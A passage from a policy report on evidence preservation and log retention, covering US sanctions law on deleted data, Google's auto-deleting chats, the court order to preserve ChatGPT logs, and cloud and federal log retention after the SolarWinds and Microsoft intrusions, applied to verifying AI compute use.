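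| Did the loss harm the other party's case? | No measures to repair harm | Measures "no greater than necessary" to repair it |
| Did the party intend to deprive its opponent of the data? | No adverse inference, dismissal or default judgment | The court may presume that the data were unfavourable, instruct the jury accordingly or decide the case against the party |

The measures to repair harm can be serious. A judge may exclude evidence that the lost data might have contradicted, or let both sides tell the jury about the loss. In the last row, the court doesn't need a separate finding of harm because, according to the drafters' commentary reproduced by the blog e-Discovery Team, intent supports the conclusions that the data were unfavourable and that the opponent would have benefited from them.

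In a hypothetical case, a developer deletes its chip allocation logs after 30 days. It trains a model throughout March, and a rival sues in October, claiming that the developer used the rival's stolen code. If nobody expected a lawsuit before May, the March logs expired before the duty to preserve them began, and the court cannot sanction the developer for their loss under Rule 37(e).

Suppose the rival's lawyers sent a warning letter on 10 April, when the logs from the first days of March were already gone but the rest still existed. If the legal department forgot to tell the engineers, and the remaining logs expired by the end of April, the developer was careless. The court could let the rival tell the jury about the loss. But it could not tell the jury to assume that the logs were damaging to the developer unless someone had let the deletion continue in order to keep the logs from the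 rival.

The drafters reasoned that a party that destroys evidence on purpose probably knows the evidence would hurt its case. A careless party may have lost data that would have helped it, so an adverse inference could give its opponent more than the data would have. The intent requirement therefore protects a company that sets a short deletion schedule for ordinary reasons, even if it is slow to recognise that its duty to preserve data has begun. Sidley's *September's Notable Cases and Events in E-Discovery* (2024) describes a 2024 New York case in which a defendant put several employees under a hold three days after their data was deleted. The judge granted sanctions but did not find intent, because the defendant had credible explanations for the delay.

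The 2006 version of the rule expressly shielded losses from the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system. Its drafters warned that a company could not let routine deletion continue in order to destroy data it had to preserve. Under the 2015 version, routine operation in good faith is still relevant to whether a company took reasonable steps to preserve the data.

The 2015 amendment covers only electronic data, so in courts that previously accepted negligence as grounds for an adverse inference, a company might still face one for carelessly scrapping AI chips, but not for carelessly losing their logs. The commentary also warns judges that breaking another retention rule does not by itself prove that a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve data for the lawsuit. If a law required cloud providers to keep chip-hour records for two years, missing records would therefore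 not automatically lead to an adverse inference unless the law contained its own presumption.

### Google's disappearing chats

Google's internal chat system deleted messages after 24 hours unless an employee switched the "history" setting on, in which case they generally lasted from 30 days to 18 months. History was off by default for all one-to-one chats, and switching it on mid-conversation preserved only later messages. The Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of the United States' Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023) describes a training exercise in which employees learned that an "off the record" chat was better than an e-mail but "not without risk", because anyone in the chat could copy the text elsewhere.

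On 30 August 2019, the Justice Department sent Google its first formal demand for evidence in an investigation of the company's search business. In November, Google replied that it had put a legal hold in place and that the hold "suspends auto-deletion". The Justice Department alleges that this was false for chats with history off, which Google kept deleting every day throughout the investigation and the first two years of the lawsuit that followed. Google had left each employee under the hold to decide which chats to keep. On 8 February 2023, Google committed to switching history on permanently, when the Justice Department was about to ask for sanctions.

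Judge James Donato, in San Francisco, was the first to rule on the practice. He was hearing a suit over Google's app store by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, and similar claims by users, developers and state governments. Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the rule does not require perfection. It also argued that the plaintiffs had not explained why the chats would contain anything missing from its contracts, e-mails and strategy documents. *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, a compilation by Edelman, a long-standing critic of the company, quotes Donato's response at a hearing in January 2023. Donato saw little doubt that the chats could have contained relevant evidence, and criticised Google for leaving each recipient of the hold notice to decide whether to preserve them.

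After the hearing, Donato found that Google had "willfully failed to preserve" relevant business communications, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) recalled in a later order. He chose a permissive adverse inference, so the jury could assume the lost chats were unfavourable to Google but did not have to. The jury found for Epic in December 2023.

The other two judges decided their cases without juries. In August 2024, Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. According to the ABA Journal, he was "taken aback" by the lengths to which Google went to avoid a paper trail, but refused sanctions because they would "not move the needle" on liability. In April 2025, Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over its advertising technology. She said Google's disregard of the rules on evidence "may well be sanctionable", according to Bloomberg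 Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*, but she too considered sanctions unnecessary because the government had already won.

In January 2024, before those rulings, the Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission updated the standard wording of their preservation letters and document demands to make explicit that the duty to preserve covers chat tools that delete messages automatically. Mehta warned that a company which leaves preservation to its employees "does so at its own peril", a remark that Taft's *Court Rules Google Violated Antitrust Laws* highlights for the law firm's clients.

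### The suspect chooses the date

An investigator decides when a quick freeze starts, but a company decides when to start a litigation hold, and a judge may review that decision years later. UBS acted on the official complaint, but Scheindlin ruled that its duty to preserve records began in April. The Justice Department argued that Google's duty began in mid-2019, partly because Google's list of withheld documents showed that in May it had begun preparing for an investigation. In both cases, the evidence for the earlier date came from the company itself.

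In a separate lawsuit over advertising, Texas and other states alleged that Google was also late in putting employees on hold, leaving out 61 of 202 relevant employees until 2022 although Texas had sent its first demand in September 2019. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* reports this allegation and the states' estimate that each relevant employee sent and received about 20,000 chat messages a year.

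A court might have even less evidence about a forbidden training run. Suppose a developer deletes logs after 30 days, and ten days after a long run ends, its lawyer privately warns of legal trouble. A hold on that day would save the logs of the run's last 20 days. If the developer instead waits until it is sued on day 200, all of the run's logs will be gone. A judge could later rule that the duty to preserve them began on day 10, but only with evidence of the warning, which might be confidential legal advice or a conversation that nobody wrote down. Scheindlin also held that the whole firm does not generally have a duty to preserve records just because one or two employees foresee a lawsuit, and perhaps only a few engineers would know that a run had crossed a legal limit.

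The duty also binds only parties to a lawsuit and those who expect to become parties. A cloud provider that rented chips to the developer has less reason to destroy the records, but it normally has no duty to keep them for someone else's lawsuit until it receives a subpoena or an order. An outsider who suspects a violation can send the developer a letter demanding preservation, which makes it hard for the developer to deny that it anticipated litigation. But the letter also alerts the developer, and it arrives only after the detection lag.

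### Proving what was in a deleted record

Scheindlin refused Zubulake an adverse inference in 2003 because Zubulake could not show what the missing tapes contained. She granted one in 2004 because copies of other deleted e-mails had survived elsewhere. She conceded that "No one can ever know precisely what was on those tapes", but inferred their contents from the recovered messages and the employees' wilful deletions. If UBS had kept no backups, she would have had much less evidence to infer from.

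Rule 37(e) eases this problem somewhat because it does not always require the injured party to prove harm. Its drafters acknowledged that requiring this proof may be unfair when only the other side knew what the data contained. The harm is still difficult to measure. In the Epic case, Google argued that the missing chats would have added nothing to its other documents, which was hard to refute without the chats.

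Surviving metadata can show how much is missing. An expert for Texas used a log Google had produced to calculate that at least 18,566 of 21,269 messages, or 87%, were lost. None of the employees in the log had personally switched history on during that period. The log showed how many messages were lost but not what they said. Billing records could do the same in a compute case, by showing that a customer used 20,000 chips for a month for which no workload content remains. A court would know that the gap was large enough to hide a forbidden training run, but the chips might equally have been serving a chatbot.

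### Whether sanctions deter deletion

The reply to both weaknesses is that a company will preserve evidence if it expects to lose more by deleting it. Scheindlin thought that in practice an adverse inference often ends a lawsuit, because a jury that hears it will rarely side with the party that destroyed the evidence. *Amended Rule 37(e)* quotes the chair of the committee that drafted the 2015 amendment, who said one aim was to "deter intentional failure to preserve" electronic data.

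The threat of sanctions had little effect on Google for more than three years. Google knew the rule, had expert lawyers and was already under investigation, but it kept its 24-hour deletion until sanctions were imminent, when one judge had held a hearing on the subject and the Justice Department was about to file its own motion. The change protected future messages, but a late change of policy would save nothing for a developer whose training run has already ended, because that run will produce no more records.

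The rulings by Mehta and Brinkema weaken deterrence further. The surviving evidence was enough for the government to win, so Google received no extra penalty for the missing chats in those cases. An adverse inference would matter most when the surviving evidence is too thin to prove a violation, but a company that leaves little evidence of its conduct may also leave little evidence of its intent. Google's training materials and its employees' messages about going "off the record" had survived, so plaintiffs could argue that it acted intentionally. Edelman concluded in June 2025 that the company had faced "no real penalty to date". That understates the instruction Donato gave the Epic jury but fairly describes the government's two cases.

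These cases are a biased sample, however, because they mostly leave out companies that preserved their records for fear of sanctions. UBS and Google may be exceptions. But their size and legal resources make them better models for a large AI developer than the average defendant, and both kept losing relevant messages after their holds began.

An AI developer might also have less to fear from a court than Google did. An adverse inference requires a lawsuit, and a secret training run may not injure anyone who could sue. Rule 37(e) governs federal civil courts, so a regulator that imposed fines through its own administrative procedure could not rely on it directly. Even if the developer could be sued, it would weigh the risk of an inference it might still rebut against the certainty of what its logs would prove.

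## The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

OpenAI has already had to preserve records of how people use its models. The New York Times sued the company on 27 December 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other news publishers brought similar suits, and a federal court in New York is hearing the cases together. One of the main questions is how often ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' articles in its answers. The best evidence is in the output logs, the stored conversations between users and the chatbot.

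These logs are workload content. They can show what ChatGPT told someone in March 2024, but not which chips produced the answer or what else those chips did that month. The case is therefore a better guide to how a court orders an AI company to preserve its records than to what chip records would contain.

### What OpenAI normally deletes

OpenAI keeps most ChatGPT conversations by default. If a user deletes one, it disappears from their account immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives the schedule for other products and lists the products that the court's order affected.

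| Product | Normal deletion | Did the order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Within 30 days for deleted or unsaved chats | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide how long to keep chats; deleted ones go within 30 days | No |
| API, the interface through which other companies build on OpenAI's models | Prompts and answers leave the logs after 30 days | Yes |
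| API with a zero data retention agreement | OpenAI never logs the prompts and answers | No |

The baseline retention period for a consumer ChatGPT conversation therefore depends on the user. A chat may be kept for years if the user never deletes it, but a user with a reason to hide it can have it erased in a month.

### 503 days from the lawsuit to the order

On 23 January 2024, four weeks after suing, the Times wrote to OpenAI that the company had to preserve users' requests and the models' output. OpenAI nevertheless continued its routine deletion. On 13 January 2025, the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve the output logs.

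Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises the exchange of evidence in the case. According to her *Order* (2025), she at first denied "wholesale preservation" after a conference on 22 January, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had chosen to delete these chats and had the right to do so under privacy laws around the world. By May, it still had not told her whether it would preserve the chats without an order, and a new letter from the publishers suggested there were a great many of them.

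On 13 May 2025, Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

The order came 503 days after the Times sued. If OpenAI had frozen its logs on the day of the lawsuit, it could have saved chats that users had deleted since about 27 November 2023. The order could save only those deleted since about 13 April 2025, because chats deleted between those dates were already gone under the 30-day schedule. OpenAI describes the data it still holds as coming from April to September 2025, which fits this calculation.

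The Times already suspected OpenAI when it sued, so the lag did not come from detection. The wait between the publishers' request and the order alone lasted 120 days, and the chats deleted in that time were lost. A US government investigator could have sent a preservation letter on the first day, but a private plaintiff has no such power and depends on the opponent's own litigation hold until a judge orders preservation.

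### What disappeared and whether it mattered

The fullest account of the losses comes from the publishers, who have an interest in making them look large. In a motion for sanctions filed on 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) claim that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had chosen not to save, along with virtually all its API logs. They also claim that OpenAI compressed consumer logs at least 24 times, tens of billions of logs in all, so that nobody could search them. Compressed logs still exist, so this last complaint is about the difficulty of access. The share of all conversations that OpenAI deleted is redacted in the public copy of the motion.

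OpenAI had a duty to preserve relevant evidence by the time it was sued, if not earlier, but the two sides disagree about how far that duty extended. Both cite Scheindlin's 2003 opinion in the UBS case. The publishers rely on it for the duty to suspend routine deletion, while OpenAI relies on it for the limits of that duty.

In its brief of 23 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) argued that preservation had to be reasonable and proportionate, and that users, not the company, had decided to delete the chats. It said the publishers had long known about its privacy policies. It also saw no reason to think the lost chats would add anything to the "many billions" it had kept, which the publishers had not yet analysed.

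The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall would be more likely to delete their chats. If so, the surviving logs would understate the copying. OpenAI replied that this was speculation and that ChatGPT was not designed to bypass paywalls. It added that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.006% of the data might be relevant.

The 0.006% figure supports OpenAI's argument about burden better than its argument about harm. Of ten billion conversations, 0.006% is 600,000, which would be a lot of evidence in a copyright case. But if the deleted chats resemble the others, the publishers can estimate the rate from the surviving chats and lose little. Their claim of prejudice therefore depends largely on whether users delete relevant chats more often than irrelevant ones.

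OpenAI proposed to test this with two anonymous random samples, one of the chats it ordinarily keeps and the other of those chats plus the ones it would ordinarily delete. The publishers rejected the proposal, which also called for both sides to ask the court to lift the order. The test would have understated any difference between kept and deleted chats because the second sample mixed them. If deleted chats made up a tenth of that sample and were twice as likely as kept chats to contain copied articles, the overall rate in the second sample would be only 10% higher than in the first. Comparing deleted chats directly with kept ones would have shown the full difference.

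The court later ordered its own sampling, for which OpenAI searched the tables that hold recent logs until they are deleted or compressed. The result is also blacked out in the public copy of the motion. Even a clear result would describe users in 2025 and could only suggest what users had deleted in 2024.

### The privacy objections

OpenAI compared the order to forbidding all Gmail users to delete e-mails because some might have sent a copied article. In its brief, it listed household budgets, wedding vows and confidential business plans among the things people tell ChatGPT. It also cited the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Riley v. California*, which recognised how much of a person's private life a mobile phone contains. Users and other outsiders also complained, and OpenAI attached some of their complaints to its brief.

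In his *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the software developer Simon Willison called the order "very worrying" and predicted that paying API customers might move to competitors that could still promise deletion. He also quoted a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wanted an "AI privilege" because he thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

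Wang denied OpenAI's first request for reconsideration within days. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan write in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that she wanted the parties to know more about the data before weighing the burden of preservation against its benefits. This is the usual argument for a freeze on deletion, since a judge can lift an unnecessary freeze but cannot restore deleted logs. On 27 May, she clarified that ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt.

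OpenAI also appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. The publishers answered that keeping more conversations would hardly be too burdensome for a company already keeping tens of billions of them, according to MediaPost. Despite the appeal, the order remained in force until the two sides negotiated its end.

While the order applied, OpenAI stored the data separately in a secure system. It said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the data, and only to meet legal obligations. It did not hand the data to the publishers. This limited the harm to users, but less than deletion would have, because stored conversations might still be stolen or a court might later order their disclosure. OpenAI also could no longer keep its promise to users to delete their data.

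### How the order ended

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved on 9 October, requires OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The preservation order had previously made no exception for any region.

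OpenAI must also continue to preserve new logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers named, wherever the users are. Most of the websites are small news sites, such as newscrab.com and worldnewsera.com. The publishers can ask to add more sites. Neither side gave up its position on the logs that OpenAI had deleted earlier.

These terms are closer to an ordinary litigation hold than the order was, because they cover accounts that the publishers had some reason to pick out. OpenAI had made a similar offer in May, to preserve the future chats of any user the publishers could show had generated relevant output. The publishers had named nobody by then, and they had little chance of doing so because the evidence about individual users was in OpenAI's logs.

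### Orders to hand over logs

While the preservation order was in force, the parties negotiated over which logs the publishers could see. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample, proposing instead to search it and produce only relevant conversations.

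Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected in December 2025 that disclosing this many logs would violate the requirement that evidence requests be proportionate. The publishers had already called OpenAI's privacy concern "simply a pretext" in a letter to Wang (News Plaintiffs, 2025). According to The National Law Review, Wang accepted that the concern was sincere but found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the evidence.

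Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported. He considered the privacy interest weaker than in a wiretap case that OpenAI had cited, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning suits chats that users left in their accounts much better than deleted chats, which OpenAI would normally have destroyed.

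The sample excluded deleted and temporary chats, as the law firm Anderson Kill noted, so it could not show whether those chats differed from the rest. The version OpenAI produced on 15 December 2025 had about 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI produced a more readable version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

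On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations, in collections of 78 million and 10 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on a way to remove identifying details and protect users. The conversations predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

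The publishers say that OpenAI had gathered the 78 million by June 2023, six months before the Times sued, for an internal project on how often its models repeated copyrighted text. If so, some of the oldest logs in the case survived because engineers had copied them for their own research, not because of the lawsuit or the order. The two collections contain no conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages to answer a question, so the publishers rely mainly on the sample of 20 million for that part of their case.

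### The request for sanctions

In a July 2026 motion, the publishers accuse OpenAI of continuing to delete logs after the order. They allege that more than a million of the 20 million conversations chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and that OpenAI replaced them with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10% of the sample, although the two figures add up to about 9%.

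The publishers also claim that OpenAI considered how to comply with the order and then took no steps to do so. That cannot be literally true, because the agreement they signed in October 2025 refers to separate data tables that OpenAI had created in response to the order. Those tables may still have missed data they should have included. In February 2026, Wang called the question of OpenAI's compliance "an ongoing issue".

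The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its logs. In January 2025, OpenAI told the court that it had no existing means of preserving only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work. The publishers say that the internal project had already produced tools for searching tens of millions of conversations. OpenAI denies misrepresenting what it could do. Both sides could be partly right, because a tool that can search a fixed research collection may not be able to check every new conversation within 30 days. Wang found that the employee who testified for OpenAI on these matters was not properly prepared and that the company's objections had obstructed the questioning.

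The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles. They also want the judge to tell the jury this and to make OpenAI pay their costs. Because there was a court order, they can use Rule 37(b), which covers disobedience of an order and does not require the proof of intent needed for the harshest sanctions under Rule 37(e). Rule 37(b) helps them only with logs deleted after 13 May 2025. For logs deleted in the 503 days before that, they must rely mainly on Rule 37(e).

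OpenAI opposed the motion in August. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the company denied violating the order, and MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes its complaint that the publishers wanted an "end run around proving their case". *Dems Say DOJ Flouted Procedure With OpenAI MDL Letter* (Weld, 2026) reported that the litigation was still pending on 20 November 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by then.

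### A freeze that covered every user

The order started as event-triggered preservation, but for 136 days it worked like blanket retention. It arose from suspicion of OpenAI, but it covered the records of millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit and had not been accused of anything. OpenAI had kept their deleted chats for up to 30 days, but immediately had to start keeping them indefinitely. Most of these people would have had no practical way to contest the order.

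The order was broad because it was hard to choose which chats to keep. If nobody can pick out the relevant records before they expire, a judge must either freeze all of them or let the relevant ones be deleted with the rest. Wang let deletion continue in January and ordered a full freeze in May. OpenAI knew far more than she did about whether a narrower filter was feasible, and it also had an interest in the answer. In a compute case, a regulator could rely less on operators' own accounts by requiring them to show in advance that they can freeze records by customer, date and cluster.

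A broad order covering only a company's chip allocation logs would do little harm to outsiders, but a delay in issuing it could lose more evidence than the delay in the ChatGPT case did. Most ChatGPT conversations survived the 503 days between the lawsuit and the order because OpenAI keeps them by default, and users like to return to old chats. Few people have a similar reason to keep year-old chip logs, and an operator that deleted all its logs after 30 days would have had none left from before the lawsuit when the order came.

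## Cloud and government logs after intrusions found late

The closest existing equivalent to a compute record is a cloud service's audit log, which lists who signed in, from which address, and what they opened, created or deleted. It might show that an account started 5,000 machines one night, but not what the machines calculated, so it is a form of usage metadata. Security teams use these logs to spot intruders and to work out afterwards what they did.

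Spies who break into a network try to stay unnoticed, so the logs of their break-in may expire before anyone discovers it. After two such intrusions were found, in 2020 and 2023, the US government and Microsoft began keeping logs for longer. The government shortened its retention period in 2026.

### SolarWinds

The Texas company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in Orion updates, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent out from late March 2020. Fewer than 18,000 customers installed one, and the White House later said the hackers had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye traced a break-in on its own network to Orion and published the discovery on 13 December 2020.

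By then the first tainted update was about 260 days old, and the break-in at SolarWinds was older. The Government Accountability Office's 2023 report *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* dates the start of the campaign to September 2019. SolarWinds has since found signs of the hackers from January 2019.

On the day of the announcement, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, told agencies to disconnect Orion, and told those with the expertise to copy the memory or disks of the affected servers first. This was event-triggered preservation with almost no delay after discovery. But an organisation that deleted its logs after 90 days had no logs from before 14 September, so it could not trace what the hackers had done in the spring and summer.

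SolarWinds said in May 2021 that it did not know exactly when or how the hackers had first got in. GAO reported in January 2022 that investigators could collect only limited evidence because agencies had preserved data to varying degrees. Longer retention would probably have filled some of these gaps, but not all, because the hackers took care to leave few traces.

### The 2021 rule for federal agencies

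The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cited SolarWinds when it set a common log retention period for civilian agencies in August 2021. OMB's *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), or memorandum M-21-31, required agencies to keep almost every kind of log for 12 months in active storage, where analysts can search it easily, and for 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper and slower. If the two periods run consecutively, they total two and a half years. In December 2020, such an archive would have reached back to June 2018, before the earliest known sign of the hackers. But the rule did not apply to SolarWinds, whose systems held the evidence of how the campaign began.

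This was blanket retention, and CISA and the FBI could ask for the logs at any time. The required cloud logs included billing data, service measurements and records of the commands that customers' software sent to the service. A rule for AI compute would need to cover much the same records.

The memorandum required agencies to keep full packet captures, which are copies of everything that passes through a network, for only 72 hours. The minimum for metadata was about 300 times as long. The equivalent for AI compute would be blanket retention of usage metadata and a three-day baseline window for workload content.

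Agencies also had to check stored logs against their hashes throughout the retention period and send an alert in near real time if a log stopped unexpectedly. Such alerts would be useful in AI data centres, because an operator that blames a gap in its logs on a technical fault could then show when the fault began and who looked into it.

Some suppliers adopted the same periods for their customers. *M-21-31 compliance*, a page from the government hosting platform Cloud.gov, describes 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cold storage for the logs of every agency that uses it. A cloud company can thus keep logs for many customers that would each struggle to do so alone, which would matter for AI developers that rent their chips.

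### The missing logs at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, secret codes that the company's systems use to certify that a user has logged in. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that studied major incidents.

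The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff saw unusual access to its email, and the next day a warning rule they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule relied on a log of when someone opened messages in a mailbox. The department had this log only because it paid for Microsoft's premium audit service, so customers on cheaper plans could not have made the same check, however long they kept their logs.

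The email thefts were about a month old at most when the State Department reported them, and the department determined that the group had downloaded around 60,000 of its messages. Microsoft had much more trouble explaining how the group had obtained the key, which dated from 2016.

In September 2023 Microsoft said the hackers had probably used an engineer's account to take a file that recorded an April 2021 system crash and accidentally included the key. It had no logs showing the theft because of its "log retention policies". In March 2024 Microsoft corrected its explanation because it had never found a crash file containing the key.

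The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, and that the intrusion was preventable. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving its September explanation uncorrected for months after admitting to the Board, in November 2023, that the explanation was inaccurate. With logs from 2021, Microsoft could have tested the explanation before publishing it. An AI developer that had deleted its records could give an equally plausible and untestable account of what its chips had been doing, whether or not it believed that account.

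On 19 July 2023, about a week after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft announced that it would give customers on its standard plan more detailed logs at no extra charge and keep them for 180 days by default instead of 90. The longer period applied to logs created from 17 October. The Board later recommended that all cloud companies include a minimum level of audit logging in their routine service at no extra charge.

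The extension would help a customer that discovered a theft of email after four or five months. It would not have explained the loss of the key, because that evidence would have been in Microsoft's internal logs, which customers never see. In May 2024, Microsoft set a goal of keeping all its own security logs for at least two years. In June 2023, a two-year archive would have reached back to June 2021, two months after the crash, so even two years might have been too short.

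The distinction between customer logs and a provider's internal records also applies to AI compute. A cloud provider may keep a customer's logs for years and still be unable to investigate a theft of model weights that went through the provider's own staff or systems. A retention rule would have to name the provider's internal records separately.

### What a median leaves out

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's arrival and discovery, which is also the detection lag for the first day of the intrusion. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes one of the largest regular collections of such figures. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant investigations in 2025, reports a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

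The 14-day median would stay the same even if the longest tenth of intrusions doubled in length, so it can't show whether 90 days of logs are enough for long intrusions. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had obtained jobs as IT workers. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies hidden access to a network, lasted an average of 393 days. Kutscher warns that 90-day logs leave the victims of such campaigns unable to see how the intruders got in or how far they went.

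The overall median is low partly because some intruders tell their victims about the intrusion to demand a ransom. Victims first heard of the intrusion from the attacker in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases. A developer that has trained a forbidden model has no reason to announce it, so the espionage figures are a better guide to how long such a violation might stay hidden.

Two medians do not determine the whole distribution of dwell times, but the exponential and long-tailed curves introduced earlier for compute violations can give a rough idea of how many intrusions would be noticed while logs from their first day still existed.

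| Log retention | All intrusions (median 14 days) | Espionage (median 122 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 87–99% | 40–42% |
| 180 days | 93–100% | 60–64% |
| 12 months | 96–100% | 75–87% |
| 30 months | 98–100% | 88–99% |

The ranges come from the two assumed curves, not from Mandiant's data. But if the median for espionage is 122 days, at least half of the victims who kept logs for 90 days had lost the record of how the intruders arrived, whatever the shape of the curve.

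The published figures may also understate the longest cases. Investigators can date an intruder's arrival only from surviving evidence, so when the logs have expired, the oldest trace may date from weeks or months after the intrusion began. The figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions. However, Mandiant's clients are organisations that called in outside investigators, and their cases may be more serious than most. Google sells security software and data storage, so it benefits from Kutscher's advice to keep logs well beyond 90 days, but the dwell times support that advice.

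### The case against longer logs

Agencies had trouble carrying out the 2021 rule. They had until August 2023 to meet all its requirements, but GAO found that only three of 23 had done so: the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Three others had reached the basic level, and 17 had not reached any level. The scale makes the failure look worse than it was, because an agency was rated "not effective" until all its systems met the basic level. One official said his agency had completed 98% of the basic requirements and still had the lowest rating.

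Officials at 17 agencies cited a shortage of money or other resources, and 17 agencies said they needed more storage. One agency collected about seven terabytes of logs a day, kept them for a year, and expected to need 70 terabytes a day to comply. Another estimated that the work would take more than nine years without extra money for contractors. A third thought it would have to triple the team that handled the data. GAO did not estimate the rule's total cost.

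Disks were probably a small part of the expense. The agency logging seven terabytes a day was storing about 2,600 terabytes. At 70 terabytes a day for 30 months, it would have to store at most about 64,000 terabytes, 25 times as much. At the $21 per terabyte used earlier for AI records, plain hard disks for that amount would cost about $1.3 million, excluding backup copies, the machines that make the logs searchable, and the people who read them. Agencies told GAO that they had struggled to fund staff, software licences and tools within the two-year deadline.

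The stronger objection is that a log doesn't protect anyone if nobody reads it. Sixteen of the 24 agencies GAO asked needed more staff to deal with security incidents. Many organisations also seem to miss what is happening on their own networks, since Mandiant found that 48% of victims learned of the intrusion from an outsider or from the attacker. The State Department caught its intruders by applying a well-chosen rule to a recent log, and a longer archive would not have helped detect them.

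OMB accepted much of this argument when it withdrew the 2021 rule on 22 May 2026. Its *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) acknowledges that the old rule had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but concludes that keeping vast amounts of data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. It gives no figures for the cost or for how often agencies had used their older logs. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) describes the replacement as more risk-based and reports that each agency must submit a new logging plan.

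| | 2021 rule | 2026 rule: stated minimum | 2026 rule: level agencies must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs easy to search | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Logs retrievable at all | 30 months | 12 months | 12 months |

The last two columns conflict, although they come from the same memorandum. The minimum is six months of searchable logs, but the level that every agency must reach within 320 days of CISA's new technical guidance requires only three months. The level that matches the minimum has no deadline. The government still requires blanket retention, but agencies now have to hand over logs to CISA and the FBI only after a known or suspected compromise.

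The shorter retention period matters mainly for intrusions that take the longest to discover. The next table shows how each period would have affected the cases above if the organisation holding the evidence had followed it.

| Event | Age when someone noticed | 90 days | 180 days | 12 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the State Department's email | About 1 month | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
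| First tainted SolarWinds update | About 260 days | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Start of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion | 393 days | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Break-in at SolarWinds, September 2019 | About 15 months | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Theft of Microsoft's key, if in spring 2021 | About 2 years | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |

Logs kept only for the new federal minimum would not cover the first four weeks of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, the period that would show how the spies got in. The table is biased in favour of long retention, because its cases became famous partly for being discovered so late. It doesn't show how many agencies would ever need a two-year-old log, and probably few would.

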